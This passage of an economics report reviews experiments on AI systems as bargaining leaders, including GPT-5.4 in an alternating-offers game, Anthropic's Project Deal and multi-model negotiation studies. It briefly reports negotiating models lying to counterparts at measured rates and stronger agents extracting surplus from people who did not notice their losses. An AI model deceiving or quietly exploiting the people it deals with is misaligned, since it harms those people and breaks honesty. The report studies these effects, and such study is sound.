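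Human extortioners without such power meet resistance, much as the programs did. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could win a 10-euro bonus for being more competitive. Those who played like extortioners earned more than their partners but, not counting the bonus, less than generous players in groups with no bonus. Their partners often defected, which lowered the partners' own earnings too, yet the extortioners did not become more cooperative. The bonus made extortion profitable, so the partners' punishment was too weak to stop it.

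A visible record can also make extortion profitable. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a game like the one between a firm and its customers. The follower wants to cooperate only if the leader is likely enough to cooperate too. Leaders met a new follower in each round. When followers saw only what the leader had done in the previous round, no leader averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. When followers saw how often the leader had cooperated so far, 34% of leaders averaged more than that payoff.

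In another version, participants chose their strategies in advance, and 59% of the leaders with a visible cooperation rate earned more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. These leaders demanded less of their followers than theory suggests. A self-interested follower would have cooperated with a leader who cooperated just over 25% of the time. Leaders could choose a rate of 50%, but about half of them chose 75%.

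## How much of the surplus would an AI leader take from people?

The programs that extorted students in those experiments followed formulas written by researchers. Companies now let language models bargain in ordinary words. Walmart uses a chatbot to agree on prices and terms with suppliers, and the clothing retailer ASOS has used one to haggle with customers. Such a system looks like a leader, but only a few experiments have had people bargain with one.

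### Code as a commitment

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006) that software can commit its owner, because finished code fixes how a program will act. A program with no instruction for a second offer can't make one, whereas a human seller who has sworn to make only one offer may make another when the buyer walks away.

In a language model, the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, have the same role as the code. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists frozen weights as the machine-learning counterpart of a credible commitment. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) bases its model on this idea. Each AI company leads by releasing a fixed version of its system, which amounts to a rule for continuing any conversation. The user follows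 by deciding how to talk to it and what to do afterwards.

The comparison is weakest on what the follower can observe. Most companies keep their models' weights secret, and even a user who had them could not tell from them how the model will bargain. At best, she sees some of the model's past replies, like a customer who judges a provider from a short record.

The company can also change how the model negotiates by releasing a new version or by rewriting the prompt, the instructions the model reads before a conversation, overnight. So although the weights bind the model during a single negotiation, they don't stop the company from changing its position over a year.

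Fixed weights also commit the model to a rule rather than to a single action, since its replies depend on what the user writes. Such a rule can work as a conditional commitment, which can let a leader take more from a follower than an unconditional one. But the rule can also work against the model. If training has made the model agreeable, it may give way when a user announces a final price, which makes the user the leader. The user can also start a new conversation and try another approach on a model that may have no memory of the first.

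Unlike the leader in the theory, an AI leader may not pick the commitment that earns it the most. Developers train a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, and its bargaining habits may be an unintended by-product of that training.

### Three sources of advantage

An AI system may end up with 60% of a surplus because of the order of moves, if it made the first offer or could not back down. It may instead be the better bargainer, quicker to work out what the other side wants and less prone to arithmetic mistakes. Or its developers may have built it to maximise its own earnings rather than to look for a deal that pleases everyone.

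What a follower can do depends on which kind of advantage the leader has. She can counter the first kind by moving first herself or by refusing to look at the commitment. Neither helps much against a more skilful opponent, and she would do better to use a good agent of her own. The third kind depends on whoever trains and instructs the system. An experiment can separate the three only if it varies one and holds the others constant, and most existing experiments vary skill.

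### An AI that makes the first offer

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports the closest test of an AI in the leader's position. In March 2026, 78 people at the University of Osaka, most of them undergraduates, divided 100 points in a game with up to three stages. The first player makes an offer. If the second player rejects it, she makes a counteroffer. If the first player rejects that, he makes a final offer, and if she rejects it, both get nothing.

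Delay is costly. At each new stage the first player's points shrink to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%. Theory works backwards from the end:

- In the third stage the first player can keep nearly all 100 points, which are worth 36 to him after two delays.
- In the second stage he therefore accepts 60 points, worth 36 after one delay. The second player keeps 40, worth 16 to her.
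- In the first stage she therefore accepts 16, and he keeps 84.

The first player leads here in a limited sense. He moves first and is more patient than the second player, but he can't commit to a single final offer. If he could, she would in theory get nothing or almost nothing.

Fu and colleagues assigned 26 people to each of three versions, and everyone played ten rounds with changing roles. In the first version, people faced each other. In the second, they faced OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and knew that nobody would receive the points it won. In the third, each participant's pay had a 50% chance of depending on what an AI player in the same role had earned against someone else, so the AI's points could become a person's money.

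| First offer | Average offer | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| person to person | 41.7 | 88.5% |
| person to AI | 38.2 | 84.6% |
| person to AI, earnings may go to a person | 38.3 | 83.8% |
| AI to person | 40.0 | 86.2% |
| AI to person, earnings may go to a person | 40.7 | 97.7% |

The AI offered exactly 40 in 128 of 130 cases when its points went to nobody, and in 125 of 130 when they went to a person. The two exceptions in the first version were offers of 16, the theoretical prediction, and 64. The AI therefore asked for 60% of the surplus in nearly every case, compared with the 84% that theory predicts and the about 58% that people asked for when facing other people.

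In this game, a second player who refuses an offer of 40 can get at most all 100 points at the next stage, and those are worth 40 to her. So 40 is the smallest offer she cannot improve on by refusing. It is also the average share that Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen found in their collection of ultimatum experiments, so the model may just have reproduced what people usually do. Fu and colleagues had given it the rules of the game but no advice on strategy.

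When the AI's points went to nobody, about one person in seven still refused its first offer. In all 18 refusals, the person's counteroffer, even if accepted, would have given them less than the offer they had turned down.

The AI also lost points by refusing offers. It turned down 41 of 260 first offers from people, then usually asked for less than it had just refused. Its average counteroffer gave the person 58 or 59 points, close to the 60 that theory prescribes at that stage. If it had calculated this way from the start, it would have accepted any first offer above 16 points.

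### What the followers kept

People who moved second against the AI earned an average of 36.7 points per round when its earnings went to nobody, and 40.2 when its earnings might go to a person. People who moved second against other people earned 38.0. On this evidence, an AI leader takes about as much as a human one. The gap between 36.7 and 38.0 is significant in a rank test but not in a regression that controls for participants' characteristics.

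The headline figures from Fu and colleagues show that people take more from an AI follower than from a human one. They report that the first mover's share of the points earned rose from 57.5% between people to 62.4% against the AI, and they describe the first-mover advantage as stronger in bargaining with AI. The figures for the AI versions cover only the rounds in which a person moved first, so they are not evidence that an AI leader would take more from people.

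Counting only agreements on the first offer, the AI earned about 58 points per round as first mover when a person might receive the money, and about 52 when its points went to nobody. In the second case, it lost just over 8 of the 60 points it asked for because of refusals. The change in the payment rule also halved the chance that a participant's own bargain would count. That reduced the money she could expect to lose by refusing, so it can't explain why refusals nearly disappeared.

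Commercial systems are closer to the version with a beneficiary, since a shop's chatbot earns money for the shop. It is unclear whether people would spare a large company as they spared a fellow student. Participants learned of the beneficiary only indirectly, from the rule for their own pay, and many said afterwards that this had little effect on their decisions.

The leader did better as people gained experience. Human first offers fell by roughly a point per round in all three versions. Acceptance of the AI's low offers rose to nearly 100% in the later rounds, and over the last five rounds people were more likely to accept a low offer from the AI than from a person. They also reported less anger and disappointment when they bargained with the AI. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when students knew that their extortioner was a fixed program and had hundreds of rounds to get used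 to it.

The study is small, with 26 people per version, one pair of discount rates and one model. OpenAI has since released stronger models. A newer system might open at 16, either on its own or because a company told it to. No participant faced a steady run of such offers.

### Do people refuse a machine more readily?

The power to refuse protects a follower in the ultimatum game only if she is willing to use it, so it matters whether she would refuse a machine as readily as a person. Fu and colleagues note in their review that earlier experiments have produced conflicting results. Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025) found that people playing a repeated ultimatum game rejected unfavourable offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a person. Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many responders would pay to face a human proposer instead of an autonomous system. Ozkes and colleagues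 (2024) used a single round and found little difference overall between human and algorithmic opponents.

In Osaka, people accepted offers below 50 at almost the same rate whether they came from the AI (86.0%) or from other people (85.3%). The studies' designs differ in ways that could explain their different results, including how often people played and how much they lost by refusing an offer.

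The results are more consistent when people make the offers. People offered less to an AI than to a person in the Osaka game, and they did the same in an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues (2025), where a language model decided on the responder's behalf. The difference is clearest for equal splits, since people proposed 50 points to another person 27 times out of 130 and to the AI 9 times out of 130.

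An AI's opening price may also influence buyers more than a human's would. Shen and Jin (2024) gave consumers imagined negotiations and found that their counteroffers stayed closer to the opening price when an algorithm had set it, because consumers thought an algorithm was better informed. If that holds for real purchases, an AI seller that names the first price has an advantage over a human seller who names the same price.

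### Suppliers that set a wholesale price

Bargaining over a supply contract is closer to the commercial uses. In *Haggling with a Bot* (Chen and Huang, 2026), people played retailers who negotiated a wholesale price and a quantity with a supplier run by a language model. Fu and colleagues report that the outcomes in most conditions were similar to those of negotiations between two people.

The exception was a condition in which the retailer carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. There the AI suppliers got higher wholesale prices and took more of the surplus. This may be because the retailer could not explain that a high price would leave her exposed to losses if demand was weak, but the result does not establish this.

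The AI suppliers also needed help to bargain steadily. According to Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen and Huang had to tell them what minimum profit to insist on. That minimum is a commitment in the ordinary sense, and the company supplies it.

### Traders in groups of three

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a trading game that separates what a system aims for from how well people and machines do overall. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, drawn from between 10 cents and a dollar. The players alternate proposing swaps over nine turns. The other two accept or decline each offer, and if both accept, one is chosen at random to trade. The proposer is a leader for that turn,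 making an offer the others can't change.

Qian and colleagues compared 216 people with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a purpose-built program. The program kept a running estimate of how much the other players valued their chips and proposed the swap with the highest expected gain for itself. Every group consisted of one kind of player, so no person played against a machine.

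With three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest possible joint gain and groups of GPT-4o players 62%. People tended to propose swapping one chip for one chip. The GPT-4o players often offered more chips than they asked for, in swaps that brought them little gain or even a loss. Other copies of the model readily accepted these offers. The purpose-built program asked for more than it gave, and the other players often turned it down.

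The self-interested program nevertheless did best as a group, achieving 74% to 80% of the possible gain, depending on the number of colours. It accepted any swap that left it better off, so resentment never blocked a profitable trade. People would probably have refused more of its proposals, as they do in ultimatum games. As leader, a language model of that generation seems more likely to leave people too much of the surplus than too little. Both models date from 2024 and are now several generations old.

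In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) put people and AI into the same version of the game. Their 243 participants could hand a turn to an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have also replaced. Players did not know whether an offer came from a person or from someone's assistant.

In these games, people who never used the assistant for their own proposals gained about 22% more than players in earlier games without AI, and slightly more than those who did use it. If the assistants had been taking surplus from people who traded unaided, those people should have done worse. However, the gain is not statistically significant once Zhu and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons, and good bargainers may have been more likely to play by hand. In the games where the assistant only gave advice, those who proposed without it showed no gain.

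### Skill without a leader

Most research on AI bargaining compares how well each side negotiates. In the studies below, neither side has the power to commit first, so the results don't directly measure the effect of leading. They are relevant here because an AI leader will also use whatever negotiating skill it has.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study by a separate group, matched students from an elite business school's negotiation courses against GPT-5. The two sides exchanged up to six rounds of messages, with the first speaker chosen at random. When haggling over the price of a property, the students kept 39.7% of the surplus over what each side would get without a deal. When negotiating a job offer with several issues to settle, they kept 53.8%.

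The two results may differ because the students had just been taught to trade one issue against another before the job negotiation. The roles may also have contributed, since the students always played the seller in the property case, which may be the weaker role, while roles were assigned at random in the job case. Still, GPT-5 was competitive with trained people in both cases, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times.

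Part of an AI's skill may come from lying. Zhu and colleagues put the lie rate of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 40% and that of GPT-5.2 at about 34%, while the rates for some xAI models were below 10%. A follower who misstates her preferences can win back much of the surplus, but an AI can also misstate its own preferences to her.

### People who did not notice that they had lost

*Project Deal* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested what happens when one side has the better agent. In December 2025, Anthropic had 69 of its employees sell each other real belongings through agents. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. The agents then posted listings and haggled without human involvement, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

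The company ran the market four times in parallel and later honoured the deals from one run. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Comparing sales of the same item across runs shows what the model was worth:

| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| as seller | price higher by $2.68 |
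| as buyer | price lower by $2.45 |
| number of deals per person | about 2 more |

The average price was about 20 dollars, so the weaker agent cost its owner about 12% to 13% on each trade. The same buyer paid 65 dollars for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and 38 dollars when Haiku did.

The owners didn't notice this. They rated the deals of Opus agents 4.05 and those of Haiku agents 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

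Refusal protects followers less when they can't tell how much the leader gains. A responder in the ultimatum game turns down a low offer because she can see that it is low, but nobody shows a trader in a used-bicycle market the price that a better agent would have obtained. Outside the laboratory, people usually don't know how much the other side values a deal, and a follower who never learns of the leader's gains won't refuse out of envy.

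In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect across more than 30 models and 5,000 games, in which agents divided items, bargained over treaties or decided which shared projects to fund. More capable agents raised the joint gain and took more from weaker ones. Play shifted from fair to exploitative somewhere within the range of leading models. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably improve its bargaining.

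An earlier thesis of the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), defines "exploitative" by comparison with a fair division, which in the first two games is the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The thesis found the clearest signs of exploitation in the games about dividing items and negotiating treaties, whereas the later paper describes treaty bargaining as the game least affected by unequal ability. The ranking of the games is therefore uncertain, though both report that capable agents do better.

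### What a prompt can commit an agent to

Capability is a poor predictor of which agent gets the larger share when the agents come from different companies. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was.

The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Against other companies' models, Alibaba's most capable model was the weakest seller, keeping only 27% of the surplus. Capability did matter for avoiding losses, since the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations and the strongest tier never did.

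Each agent's prompt stated how fast a deal would lose value with delay, both for itself and for the other side. Differences in these rates accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment produced.

In bargaining theory, a patient player gets more because she loses less by waiting. She can't choose how patient she is, but a company that sends an agent can set the agent's patience to any number. Schelling observed that a negotiator can bind himself by sending a representative with instructions the representative may not change, and a prompt that makes an agent more patient than its owner works in much the same way. The order of moves does matter here, because the company sets the number before the talks begin, and the other side's agent learns it and then has to bargain with an opponent who seems in no hurry. Liang and Xu find that choosing the number well raises a company's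 earnings, although the best setting depends on the role and the model.

If both companies do this, they are back in the position of two people who each buy a ticket before hearing from the other. Delay was already the main source of waste in these negotiations. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, while theory predicts 1.25, and at the experiment's discount rates the delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible surplus.

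In Project Deal, Anthropic found no significant effect of telling an agent to bargain hard. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. This is compatible with the finding that prompts matter, because an asking price or a discount rate changes what an agent will accept, whereas an instruction to be tough changes its manner.

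These results may not carry over to current models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released successors to the leading models in these experiments, and the differences between companies that Liang and Xu measured could change with any new version.

### Several leaders competing for one follower

A person who can choose between AI systems is in a better position than one who has to deal with a single leader. Collina and colleagues show that competition between the systems can protect the person choosing, even if every system has the wrong aims.

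In one example, a doctor consults AI systems about treatments. Each system comes from a drug company, so its aims include both the patient's recovery and sales of that company's drugs. Because one company's extra sale is another's loss, these biases cancel when averaged over all the companies, leaving the doctor's own aim. The general condition is that some weighted average of the companies' aims comes close to the user's.

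Suppose the companies fix their systems, and the doctor tests each one and then uses whichever serves her best. If even the best one served her much worse than a perfectly aligned system would, switching to an aligned system would raise her payoff. Her payoff is the average of the companies' payoffs, so at least one company would also gain from the switch. That company could cause the switch alone by offering the aligned system, which she would then choose. The original situation was therefore not an equilibrium, and in equilibrium she gets nearly what an aligned system would give her.

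Collina and colleagues prove similar results for a user who talks to all the systems before she decides, under stronger assumptions about what she can learn from the conversations. They also checked the condition on averages by having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the user, and under 100 rewordings of it, which stood in for imperfectly aligned systems. A weighted average of the systems matched the user much better than the best single system did.

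The argument fails if the biases all point the same way. Every shop's chatbot is biased toward higher prices, so no average of the sellers' aims would match the buyer's. The argument also requires that the doctor can tell which system serves her best, but the owners of the Haiku agents could not tell which served them best.

### A leader that gives weight to the follower

The following calculation, which is new to this report, shows how much weight the follower's interests need if the developers build them into the leader. It uses the quantity game with *t* = 1, where a selfish leader reduces the follower's payoff to about 44% below its Nash level.

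If the leader commits to *x*, he earns *x*(1 − *x*)/2 and the follower earns (1 − *x*)²/4. Let him maximise his own payoff plus *w* times hers, with *w* between 0 and 1:

*x*(1 − *x*)/2 + *w*(1 − *x*)²/4.

Setting the slope to zero gives 1 − 2*x* = *w*(1 − *x*), so he chooses

*x* = (1 − *w*)/(2 − *w*),

and her payoff is 1/(4(2 − *w*)²).

| Weight *w* | Leader's output | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Market price |
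|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.250 |
| 1/4 | 0.429 | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.286 |
| 1/2 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| 3/4 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

If the leader gives no weight to the follower's payoff, she gets 1/16. If he counts her payoff half as much as his own, he produces his Nash output and she gets her Nash payoff of 1/9, so a weight of one half is only enough to undo the harm that his leadership does to her. If he counts her payoff as much as his own, he withdraws from the market and she gets the whole 1/4, because one firm alone earns more than two firms together.

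Raising the weight *w* from 0 to 1/4 lowers the leader's payoff by 0.0026 and raises the follower's by 0.0191, more than seven times as much. Near the leader's selfish optimum, a small change in his output barely affects his own payoff but has a first-order effect on hers.

The weight he must give her payoff to restore it to the Nash level depends on the game. In this family of games it is *t*/2, so if his choices matter half as much to her, the weight is 1/4. When *t* is negative, as when they compete on price, she gets more than her Nash payoff even if he gives her no weight.

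Buyers in this market pay more when the leader is kinder to the follower. The price doubles from 1/4 to 1/2 as *w* rises from 0 to 1. An AI seller that looked after rival sellers in this way would help them charge more. Which people the system counts as followers can matter as much as how much weight it gives them.

When two sides divide a fixed sum, putting a weight below 1 on the other player's points doesn't change the proposer's offer. A proposer who keeps 100 − *s* and gives away *s* values the outcome at 100 − *s* + *ws*, which falls as *s* rises for every *w* below 1. Even at a weight of 0.99, the proposer offers the least that the other player will accept. GPT-5.4's offer of 40 therefore can't come from a moderate concern for the other player's points. It fits a system that predicts that low offers will be refused, or one that follows a norm about fair shares. Only the second would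 keep offering 40 to people who had stopped refusing low offers.
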